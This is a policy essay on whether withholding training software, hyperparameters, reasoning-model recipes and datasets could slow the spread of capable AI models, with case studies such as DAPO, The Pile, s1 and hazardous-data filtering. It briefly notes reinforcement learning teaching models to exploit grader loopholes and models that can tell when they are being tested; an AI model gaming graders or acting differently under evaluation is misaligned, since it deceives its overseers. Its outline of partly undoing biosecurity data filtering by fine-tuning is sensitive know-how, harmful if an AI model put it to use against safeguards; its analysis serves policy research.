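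A developer can keep its training software from spreading by not releasing it. It gives up little by doing so, and the developers of five of the nine models in Cottier's case studies did not release their training code anyway. But the code that spread most widely came from NVIDIA, a chip vendor. NVIDIA has no closed model to protect in the way OpenAI did, and withholding the code would make its own chips harder to use. If NVIDIA stopped publishing, a competing chip maker would have a strong reason to publish its own training software, since a new chip is hard to sell without software that trains popular kinds of model on it.

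Delaying release looks somewhat more promising, because training software becomes outdated. The 2021 methods were designed for models that use every parameter for every token, and the best settings for an H100 are wrong for a GB200. If a developer waits a year or two, its strongest rivals may no longer want the code. Academics, independent groups and anyone restricted to older chips would gain most from it. Whether delay helps therefore depends on whether the goal is to limit competition at the frontier or to limit the number of actors who can train a capable model at all.

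A developer could instead publish a general framework and withhold the parts that make it fast. *MegaScale* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much time those parts save. It reports that ByteDance's in-house system trained a model of GPT-3's size up to 1.34 times as fast as the publicly available Megatron-LM, so an imitator with only Megatron-LM would need up to about a third more chip time. The techniques for mixture-of-experts models may save more. Yan and colleagues reduced the share of training time lost to traffic between experts on the H100 from 30–40% to under 5%, which would shorten training by roughly 26–37% if nothing else slowed down. The real gain is smaller because part of the chip has to handle the traffic.

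Such a penalty would hurt a university more than a large company, but it wouldn't stop either. Moving from the H100 to the GB200 makes a bigger difference than the penalty does. The penalty also lasts only until someone else publishes the fast parts of the software, as DeepSeek has already done.

Restrictive licences are the weakest option against anyone determined. A licence gives the owner grounds to sue, which might deter a company like Meta but not a group that trains in secret or in a country whose courts won't enforce it. A new licence also can't withdraw copies people already have. DeepEP carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright notice. Ecosyste.ms' *DeepEP*, a page in its index of open-source projects, already listed 68 forks (copies other users had made to work on) on 25 February 2025, during the week of the releases.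 It is a separate legal question whether export rules can apply to code that anyone may download.

Cottier doubts that charging for training software would deter anyone who can afford the compute. He thinks openness matters because developers need to combine the code with their own and often rewrite large parts of it. A vendor could sell a program that customers can run but not edit. This would be a real obstacle to unusual projects, but the vendor would also lose outside improvements like the patch for reinforcement learning.

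Coding models weaken all of these restrictions. They are fairly well suited to writing training software, because a programmer can test a fast routine against a slow but correct one and measure the gain in speed, which gives the model clear feedback. A published paper may then be enough to reconstruct much of the missing code. Faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together are harder to fix, because finding them takes a large cluster, and anyone with such a cluster probably already has enough engineers. Cottier's two-month estimate for EleutherAI assumed that people would write the code by hand in their spare time. If the code stayed private, a similar group with a good coding model would probably lose less time, and might have to wait for chips anyway.

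## Method details and the timing of publication

Someone who has downloaded good training software still has to choose its settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and how much text to process at once. Developers that keep their code and weights private have often published these settings anyway. Nearly all the developers in Cottier's case studies did so, while only EleutherAI released its full dataset. Cottier's best guess is that developers publish them because other researchers trust a result more when they could reproduce it. He adds that talented people prefer to work where they can publish this way.

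### What published settings save

Developers usually tune a large model by running many experiments on smaller ones and looking for a pattern that extends to the larger size. They may then have to test a few learning rates over a significant part of a full training run. OpenAI skipped some of this work for GPT-3 because earlier papers had shown that bigger models can use larger batches of text but need lower learning rates. An imitator who copies the final values can avoid most of the search.

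Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters of a GPT-3-like model saves an imitator 8% of the total compute it needs, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. For a replication of GPT-3 at Meta's costs, this comes to about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). The estimate is based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. He first guessed that the search for hyperparameters takes up 35% of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry laboratory told him it was maybe 10%, and definitely between 1% and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved the result because settings for similar models would have been public even if OpenAI had not published GPT-3's.

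EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings, and Cottier thinks this shortened its project of about 14 months by two weeks (with a range of zero to six). He thinks OpenAI's training code would have saved it two months. Saving two weeks would rarely decide whether a well-funded company goes ahead. Having the settings matters more to a group that can afford only one attempt, since a bad learning rate can ruin the run.

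These estimates are about pretraining, for which researchers already had many rules of thumb by 2020. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was much newer when DeepSeek published its method, and the missing details mattered more.

### What DeepSeek left out of R1's recipe

DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, in January 2025. The company described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The central algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question, and for problems in mathematics or programming an automatic check scores each one. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

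advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit called the clip stops any single update from changing a token's probability too much.

Other groups could start work from this information, but it was apparently not enough to reproduce DeepSeek's results. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tried GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported an experiment with the same starting model, so the two results are fairly comparable. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts, against 47% in DeepSeek's experiment. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical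 details out of its paper, and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble.

It then worked out what was going wrong and made four kinds of change:

- The usual clip lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update. A token at 1% can only get to 1.2%, while one at 90% is hardly restricted at all. Unusual ideas therefore die out and the model's answers become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone.
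- If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The team discarded such questions and kept sampling until the batch was full of useful ones.
- GRPO averages over each answer before it averages over the group, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. The team gave every token the same weight.
- An answer that runs past the length limit gets a penalty even if its reasoning is sound. The team first ignored these answers in training, and then added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit.

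The scores rose as the team added the changes one after another:

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clip | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Discarding all-right and all-wrong groups (the full method) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's experiment on the same model | 47 |

The full method beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps. The team published its code, its settings and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. The gain from each change depends on the order in which the team added them, so the last change may not add eight points by itself. The experiment also covers only mathematics and a model far smaller than R1.

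The team probably found settings that differ from DeepSeek's own. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives many of DeepSeek's settings, including a clip ratio of 10 for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning. It describes the clip as crucial, because a low value makes the model worse and a high one can make training unstable. Both teams seem to have found the usual clip too tight, but they loosened it by very different amounts. Keeping settings secret therefore gives a developer less protection, since an imitator can use any values that work.

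The episode took about two months. The delay was short, but the team had a large company's chips and engineers. A university group working alone might have been delayed for much longer.

### How partial disclosures add up

Several groups contributed to the resulting recipe. DeepSeek created GRPO in 2024 by simplifying PPO, an algorithm from 2017, and showed with R1 how far GRPO could go with simple rewards. The ByteDance-led team supplied a way to make it stable. By August 2025, the improved formula was background material in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning methods for reasoning. Swift's *DAPO*, part of the documentation for an open-source training toolkit, explains the 0.28 limit to users, so they no longer need to read any of the papers.

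Partial secrecy works badly when developers withhold different details. Suppose, for illustration, that a recipe has 20 details and five developers each publish a random half of them. The chance that all five omit a particular detail is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so a careful reader would find more than 19 of the 20 on average. If all five withheld the same ten details, the reader would still lack ten. Real developers presumably fall between these two cases, because they all have a reason to hide whatever gives them the biggest advantage.

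Combining published methods still takes work. Yu and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, small differences in data or hyperparameters can grow into large differences in the result. Settings taken from five papers may therefore fail when combined, and an imitator has to pay for training runs to find out.

### Delaying publication

A developer that intends to publish can still choose when. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. In both cases, he allowed three months for evaluation and writing. He guessed that GPT-3's training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. Gopher's documentation dates the model to December 2020, 12 months before its paper.

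Gopher's date is more certain than GPT-3's, and Cottier had low confidence in the GPT-3 figure. The three months allowed for evaluation and writing are a guess for both models. If that work took five months, the avoidable delay falls to two months for GPT-3 and seven for Gopher.

These delays were at least partly due to worry about the effects of publication. An OpenAI staff member told Toby Shevlane that delaying the GPT-3 paper was something the company could do about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human intellectual work, but also said "it's months, it doesn't really count." At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving said that the company withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to reduce the spread of things that might cause harm. Cottier infers that it delayed the paper for the same reason. Someone at an AI laboratory also told him that Google had probably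 delayed its PaLM paper by a couple of months, but he never learned why.

Cottier thinks it likely that the GPT-3 and Gopher delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. How much a delay achieves depends on how soon someone else would have found and published the same thing. If the developer waits D months and another discoverer would have needed T, outsiders lose whichever is shorter. Under Commey's assumption of a constant rate of discovery, with an average wait of m months:

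expected delay = m × (1 − e^(−D/m))

The table uses two values of m. Six months is Cottier's guess for independent discovery in the GPT-3 case, and two months is roughly how long the ByteDance-led team took to fill the gaps in R1's recipe.

| Publication held back for | Expected delay if others need 6 months on average | Expected delay if others need 2 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.9 months | 1.7 months |
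| 6 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 9 months | 4.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 5.9 months | 2.0 months |

These are illustrations, since neither value of m is a measured average. They suggest that an embargo has most of its effect in the first few months, at least for details that several groups are close to finding. A long embargo makes more sense for a detail that outsiders could find only by repeating a very expensive training run.

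A developer that waits may lose the credit if a rival publishes first. The OpenAI staff member described the months before the GPT-3 paper as tense for this reason. Cottier thinks developers should look harder at whether they are really in a race to publish. He thinks OpenAI could plausibly have waited longer and still been first, but he didn't have enough evidence to be confident.

### What developers disclose now

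Google DeepMind's rules are the best documented, because of a *Financial Times* investigation in April 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

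According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind answered that researchers learn early on under the rules what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both claims may be true, but a laboratory can publish many papers and still withhold the few that would help a competitor.

The company's reported motive is mainly commercial, which affects what it withholds. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also suppressed findings that made its own models look weak, and some about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such findings help outsiders judge models but are of little use for building them. Cottier wanted exceptions for outside scrutiny, but a review process that serves the company's market position may withhold the findings that scrutiny requires.

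Most of this comes from one newspaper's interviews. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules may have changed since. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and that some of the engineers she interviewed expect Google to control the laboratory more closely.

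OpenAI has disclosed less about its methods since GPT-3. It did not publish the training recipe when it announced its reasoning model o1. Yu and colleagues list o1 among six reasoning models whose developers had concealed the key steps of their reinforcement learning. The others are Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5.

There is less evidence about how Anthropic decides whether to publish training research. Its published findings about how it tests its models reveal little about this. One example is its report on Claude Mythos Preview, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites for the problem of models that can tell when someone is testing them.

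Chinese developers differ in how much they disclose about their methods. DeepSeek first gave an outline and later a much fuller account. ByteDance published everything needed to repeat the DAPO experiment, although it runs its large training jobs on an in-house system. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released weights, but Yu and colleagues consider their published reinforcement learning recipes incomplete. A developer can therefore release weights while being fairly secretive about method, or disclose its method without releasing weights.

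In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that, in every year until AI transforms society, the top three language model developers would be more closed on average than they were then. The prediction looks right so far. OpenAI and Google both disclose less about their most valuable methods, and Google is doing so for a reason he predicted, to keep an advantage over competitors.

The forecast depends on which developers are the top three in a given year. Cottier had Google, DeepMind and OpenAI in mind, and the first two have since merged. According to Nolan, by August 2026 Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an independent index. If a developer as forthcoming as DeepSeek reached the top three, the average could shift back towards openness.

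### Ways to keep know-how inside

Internal review is the easiest option to adopt, because a company can impose it alone. A reviewer could allow a paper's findings to be published without the settings, or hold the paper for six months. The reviewer has to judge a paper by what it adds to what is already public, since an appendix that looks harmless may supply the last detail someone else needs to make a method work. The authors are often best able to judge this, but they have an interest in publishing.

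Developers could also agree privately to withhold the same details. In a small precedent, AI21 Labs trained a model similar to GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's cautious release schedule, although it disagreed with OpenAI about the risks. It said it did this out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Such courtesy could work among a few companies whose staff know each other. It would not have stopped the ByteDance-led team, which wanted to publish what others had left out. A wider agreement would need to include universities and companies that gain from openness.

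Stricter measures would change how people work. Scher, who studies how governments could verify a halt to frontier research, describes secure rooms without personal devices, monitoring software on work computers and staff who review research before publication. A company could use similar measures to protect its own methods. It could also compartmentalise research, so that each team knows only its part of the method.

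Compartments would probably slow the company down. Reinforcement learning has many interacting parts, and an engineer who can't see the data or the reward rules may not be able to work out why a run has failed. The ByteDance-led team found its fixes by looking at answer lengths, rewards and the variety of the model's answers together. A company under pressure from rivals might accept slower work to protect a few especially valuable methods, but it is hard to imagine one doing so for all its research.

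Methods are also harder to protect from theft than weights. Stealing a model like GPT-3 requires moving hundreds of gigabytes, and a company can limit and monitor the traffic that leaves its servers. But an employee can memorize a detail such as the upper clip value of 0.28. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and he doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. He still thinks securing methods and data would delay others at first, and that outsiders might then have to rely on public work several months behind the frontier.

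People also carry these secrets from one company to the next. In one week of June 2026, Nolan reports, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on protein structure, to Anthropic. A six-month embargo on a paper does little to keep its methods from a rival that hires one of its authors before the embargo ends. Nobody outside the companies knows what, if anything, these two researchers passed on. But both moved between leading developers, so an embargo could still keep the same knowledge from universities and smaller companies.

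Secrecy may encourage people to leave, since researchers build their reputations on published work. Some DeepMind staff complained about this, according to *Shifting Tides*, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the 2026 departures. The employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind and the chance of getting shares in a company before it goes public. Shazeer also went to OpenAI, which isn't known for publishing its methods. For senior people at least, money and work at a leading lab may outweigh the wish to publish. The incentive to publish may be stronger for people who have yet to build a reputation, and one way to build it is to publish details that others left out. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted *DAPO* for its main track in 2025.

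Internal security cannot stop others from rediscovering a method independently. Scher notes that around half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less computing capacity than eight NVIDIA H100 chips provide. A university or a small company can afford a cluster of that size, which Scher considers effectively undetectable.

Details that matter only at large scale are better protected. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, whom Scher cites, said in 2025 that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in bigger ones. A developer that has run the large experiments knows which ideas to ignore. Outsiders can't easily learn this from papers, which mostly report what worked. But staff who leave take this knowledge with them, and Nolan reports that Dean and Shazeer both left Google in the summer of 2026.

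AI research agents, which plan and run experiments themselves, would speed up rediscovery. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research within several years, perhaps all of it. Tuning, like writing training software, gives them clear feedback because every trial ends with a score. An agent could read all the papers that only partly describe their methods, list the missing details and try hundreds of ways to fill them in. That would shorten the delay caused by missing expertise, such as the weeks that EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's settings. The trial runs would still require compute, so an imitator could still need something like Cottier's 8% of compute to find withheld settings. The rivals with the most chips and the best agents would recover them first.

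## Datasets

Someone with training software and good settings still needs data, and some kinds are much harder to recreate than others. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of general text, much of which anyone can download. Developers improve this text by selecting the best documents and by having models rephrase them or write new ones. Later stages use examples that set out a problem, the reasoning steps and the answer, as well as reinforcement-learning tasks that a program can grade. Data on dangerous subjects, such as the biology of pathogens, can appear at any stage. Nobody has measured most of the delays in this table, so the last column is a rough judgement.

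| Data | What it takes to recreate | Likely delay if one owner withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining text | Downloading and cleaning web pages, or copying an open corpus | Almost none in English, more in languages with little text online |
| Curated or synthetic text | Trial runs to learn which text helps, and a lot of compute to generate more | Weeks to months |
| Worked reasoning examples | A strong model to write them and a good way to choose questions | Weeks to a few months |
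| Tasks with automatic graders | Little for mathematics, skilled labour for realistic office or software work | Almost none for mathematics, perhaps many months for specialist work |
| Data on dangerous subjects | A download if it is already public, laboratory experiments if it isn't | None for public data, possibly years for new measurements |

### The Pile

EleutherAI built The Pile to train models like GPT-3. Collection began almost as soon as the GPT-3 paper appeared and ran from 1 June to 1 September 2020, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022). At the time, the only single source with enough human-written text was data derived from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. The contributors worked in their own time, and those who collected new datasets were invited to co-author the paper on The Pile.

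*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 18% of the mix, biomedical articles 14%, and Books3, a set of books copied from a private file-sharing site, 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The team published its processing code, so others could rebuild the dataset or make their own version.

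Much of The Pile's value came from its choice of sources. Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on The Pile and on two corpora drawn only from Common Crawl. The models trained on The Pile did better on text from all 22 of its sources, as expected since only they had trained on those sources, but they also did better on separate tests. The team repeated the sources it thought best, so Wikipedia appears three times in training for every pass through the web pages. At the paper's rate of about 0.29 tokens per byte, The Pile holds about 260 billion tokens, or 395 billion with the repeats. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion. EleutherAI therefore had enough text for a full replication of GPT-3 but fell short because it lacked enough chips.

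Black, Biderman and colleagues trained the model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) on The Pile, and seven of the dataset's twelve authors also worked on the model. Meta used part of The Pile for OPT-175B, which saved it from collecting that data, but it still had to clean and test it. According to *Dolma* (2024), which surveys the data behind several models, Meta used eight of the 22 sources. Those eight make up about 43% of The Pile by raw size. The others had caused sudden jumps in the size of the training updates, a sign of instability, when Meta tried them on a model with a billion parameters. *OPT* (2022) also warns that The Pile is "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advises later users to remove more of them.

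The Pile was used well beyond those two projects. Biderman and colleagues list AI21 Labs among its users, and papers that used parts of it include one from Anthropic and one from NVIDIA and Microsoft. These companies could have collected their own text, so their use of The Pile shows only that it was convenient.

Cottier estimates that the lack of large datasets and of code to process raw text delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks, with a 90% interval of one to ten weeks. He reasoned that removing duplicates had taken several days and that the whole job must have taken at least ten times as long. Collection took three months, which suggests even more work. But it ended in September 2020, and the team's training code repository dates only from December, so much of the work on data may not have delayed the model. On the other hand, the people collecting text might otherwise have started on the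 code sooner. Four weeks seems a reasonable guess, though the true delay could easily be near the bottom of the interval.

Data also cost much less than compute. In the summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that GPT-3's unprocessed dataset cost $660,000 to produce, including labour (90% interval $270,000 to $1.3 million). He estimates that total compute for an average project to build a GPT-3-like model cost 31 times as much (7 to 97 times). The ratio shrinks as chips improve. By his estimate, Meta spent $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, about nine times the cost of the GPT-3 dataset. EleutherAI's volunteers gathered a comparable amount of text without pay.

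### Pretraining text since The Pile

Imitators today have far more open data to choose from. RedPajama-v2, one of the open corpora that *UltraX* (2026) draws on, contains about 30 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as The Pile. *UltraX* took 20 billion tokens from each of five such corpora to test a method of cleaning text. Two of the five are refined versions of another, FineWeb, so open datasets also improve as developers build new releases from earlier ones.

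Open datasets can now also avoid copyright trouble. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size. Those Llama models were years behind the frontier by then, but they were useful. A developer who withheld another general English corpus now would hardly delay anyone.

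Small teams working in other languages depend much more on open text. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens from three openly licensed sources, with roughly two passes through the data. Repeated text works nearly as well as fresh text for up to about four passes, so a small corpus can support more training than its size suggests. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model, building the corpus took longer than training. The developers gave up reviewing how each dataset was made and accepted anything on Hugging Face with an open licence. They had 8.8 billion tokens of text translated into Tamil but used only about 1.5 billion, because translated instructions had made an earlier model worse. Withholding datasets would set back teams like these more than most, although few people who worry about the spread of AI models are worried about these teams.

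New web text is becoming harder to collect legitimately. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. Within about a year, site owners had restricted more than 5% of C4's text, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions are requests that a crawler can ignore, but they still make existing copies more valuable.

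*From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026) describes most large developers as opaque about their training data, and increasingly so. EleutherAI's *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that developers commonly cite the threat of copyright lawsuits as the reason. Fear of litigation is therefore already producing some of the secrecy Cottier wanted, though for unrelated reasons. EleutherAI objects that this secrecy harms transparency, accountability and innovation.

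Curated and synthetic text is harder to replace. For Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web text, a trillion were in other languages and 800 billion were code. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the generating model had 8 billion parameters (an assumed size), it would have needed around 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or 40% of what it took to train GPT-3. An imitator who can't copy such a dataset has to repeat that computation.

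The methods for making synthetic training text are easier to copy than the text itself. DatologyAI's rephrasing builds on a published approach, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the kinds of synthetic material in the model's corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens, such as summaries of code, new tests and translations from one programming language to another. A rival that reads these reports still has to find out by experiment which material helps and in what proportion. Withholding the finished text therefore sets an imitator back more than withholding plain web pages would, because the imitator needs chips and some weeks of trial runs to replace it.

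### Worked reasoning examples

A tiny reasoning dataset can have a large effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write reasoning and an answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by discarding badly formatted questions and any that either of two smaller models could answer, then picking from the rest to cover many subjects, favouring questions with long solutions. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

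These are the percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| The 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the jump from 26.7% to 50% is seven more correct answers, and the gap between the last two rows is a single question. The general pattern is still fairly convincing. Training on carefully selected data improved the model nearly as much as training on 59 times more data, and took about 7 chip-hours instead of 394. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $14 instead of about $800. The team raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, by making the model continue whenever it would have stopped early.

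The open project OpenThoughts built a large reasoning dataset, with 1.2 million examples in its final version. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps of building such a dataset, including where the questions come from, how to filter them and which model should write the answers. Collecting up to 16 answers to the same question was a good way to enlarge the set. Answers from Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B made better training material than answers from DeepSeek's R1, although R1 scored higher on tests. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the final dataset scored 53% on AIME 2025, 51% on a set of recent programming problems and 54% on GPQA Diamond.

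DeepSeek released a reasoning model of the same size in January 2025 and kept its 800,000 training examples private. The OpenThoughts model, published that June, beat it by 15, 17 and 21 percentage points on the three tests. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects used different starting models and teachers, and OpenThoughts had more examples. But it suggests that keeping this dataset private gave DeepSeek a lead of less than five months.

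Both experiments began with a strong model. A thousand examples can't contain all the mathematics needed for AIME, and the usual explanation for their effect is that they teach a model to reason at greater length with what it learned in pretraining. An imitator starting from a weak model would gain much less. It would also need a teacher model to generate the examples, and s1 used a closed Google model that outsiders could query. Withholding the examples does little while such teachers are available.

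### Tasks with automatic graders

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs problems and a reliable way to score attempts at them. In mathematics this is easy, since a program can compare the model's final answer with the right one, and the *DAPO* problem set is already public. Software is harder because each task needs a working copy of a program and tests that detect whether the model has fixed it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this by planting bugs that made existing tests fail in programs from 128 public repositories, and produced about 50,000 tasks for roughly $1,360.

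Training environments cost much more to build for work that has no ready-made test. To train a model to prepare company accounts, for example, a developer needs imitations of the software accountants use, realistic invented records and a grader that recognises good work in its many forms. The grader must also resist cheating, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit any loophole that earns a high score. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year.

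A company spending that much has a strong reason to keep the results to itself, so a policy would have little published material to restrict. The weak point is the suppliers, because several firms build these environments for sale, and one that has built an accounting environment for one laboratory can sell something similar to the next. Secrecy at the laboratory would then delay only developers who can't afford the supplier. Withholding probably matters more for these environments than for any other data that developers use for ordinary skills, although the cheap ones, for mathematics and simple coding, are already public.

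### Structured access

Cottier proposed that AI developers and data curators stop open-sourcing large new datasets. Where there is enough demand, he suggested structured access, in which the owner lets others train models on a dataset without giving them a copy. He believed the idea was new and wanted more research first. He thought it was probably worth doing, partly because data might become scarcer and easier to control, and a system should exist before then.

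He doesn't specify a design, but a workable one might start with an applicant telling the owner who they are and what they want to train. If the owner approves, the applicant would write the training code using a small sample of the data, then send the code to a computing environment with no internet connection, where it would run on the full dataset. The environment would log every file the code reads, how much compute it uses and everything it writes, and a reviewer would check the output before releasing it.

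Medical research offers a precedent. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for studying patient records, has researchers write their code on dummy data and then runs it on the real records, which they never see. Staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient, and the platform publishes a log of the work. Staff can check these results because they are mostly tables and charts, whereas a training run produces billions of numbers that no reviewer can inspect. Models memorise parts of their training text, and a dishonest user could write code to make a model memorise as much as possible. To stop the user from taking that text away inside the model, the owner would have to keep the weights too and let the user query the model through an interface, which many researchers would find too restrictive.

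Such a system would prevent republication and stop outsiders from adding the data to new corpora, as they did with FineWeb. The owner would have a record of who trained what and could revoke someone's access. It would not stop a person from collecting the same public web pages.

Structured access is also harder to provide for large datasets. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens takes up roughly 100 terabytes, which is manageable, but the controlled environment would also need the chips to train a large model on it, and few dataset owners could provide them. A leading developer would be reluctant to run its secret training code on a rival's machines, and can gather its own text anyway. Structured access to web text would mostly serve universities and small companies, which would not have been quick imitators even without the restrictions.

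The approach fits graded tasks better. A training environment can already run as a remote service that scores the attempts a user's model sends, so the owner never has to hand over the grader, which is the expensive part. Users would see the tasks and could copy them. With enough scored attempts, they could also build a rough imitation of the grader, but the owner would notice someone requesting far more scores than a training run needs.

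### Data on dangerous subjects

The case for restricting data is strongest where a small amount of it creates most of the danger. The main example is biology, where most data has nothing to do with weapons but a small part links changes in a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most data would stay open, and restrictions would tighten as the risk rises. Approved researchers would use the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments.

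New measurements of this kind come from laboratory experiments that need specialists, equipment and often high-containment facilities. Nobody can recreate them by crawling the web, so withholding them could delay an imitator for years. This does not apply to viral genomes that are already in public databases. The main drawback of restricting data is that scientists who work on vaccines and outbreaks need the same data quickly, which is a good reason to keep the restricted category narrow.

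A developer can also remove hazardous material from its own training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to assess them. This filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

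The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted this well for as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, failed more than ten times sooner. But 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, and fine-tuning on it needs a similarly small share of the original compute. The hard part for an attacker is gathering that much relevant text. Filtering also fails if the attacker puts a dangerous document in the prompt, since the filtered models could still use information provided there.

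Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is a less encouraging case. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting such sequences. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans could undo this. The fine-tuned model predicted human viruses it had not seen better than both the original model and a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. It also gained some ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, although that virus was not among the 110. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

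A score of 0.6 is not much use to anyone planning an attack, but the experiment shows that someone can partly undo the removal with a modest number of genomes. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. They most likely differ because the missing genomes were free to download, whereas hundreds of millions of tokens of text on biological threats are not. If so, removing data from a model protects it only while the data stays hard to get elsewhere, and developers who release filtered models have an interest in tiered access to the data they removed.

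### Withdrawing a dataset after release

All of these proposals work better before publication than after. The owners of several datasets have tried to withdraw them, for privacy or copyright reasons rather than to slow AI, and the results have been discouraging.

In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, surveillance video of people on its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reviewed about 1,000 papers to see how researchers had used these two datasets and a third. Both withdrawn datasets were still in use. Other people had kept copies or made new datasets from them, and withdrawing the originals did not remove these derived datasets.

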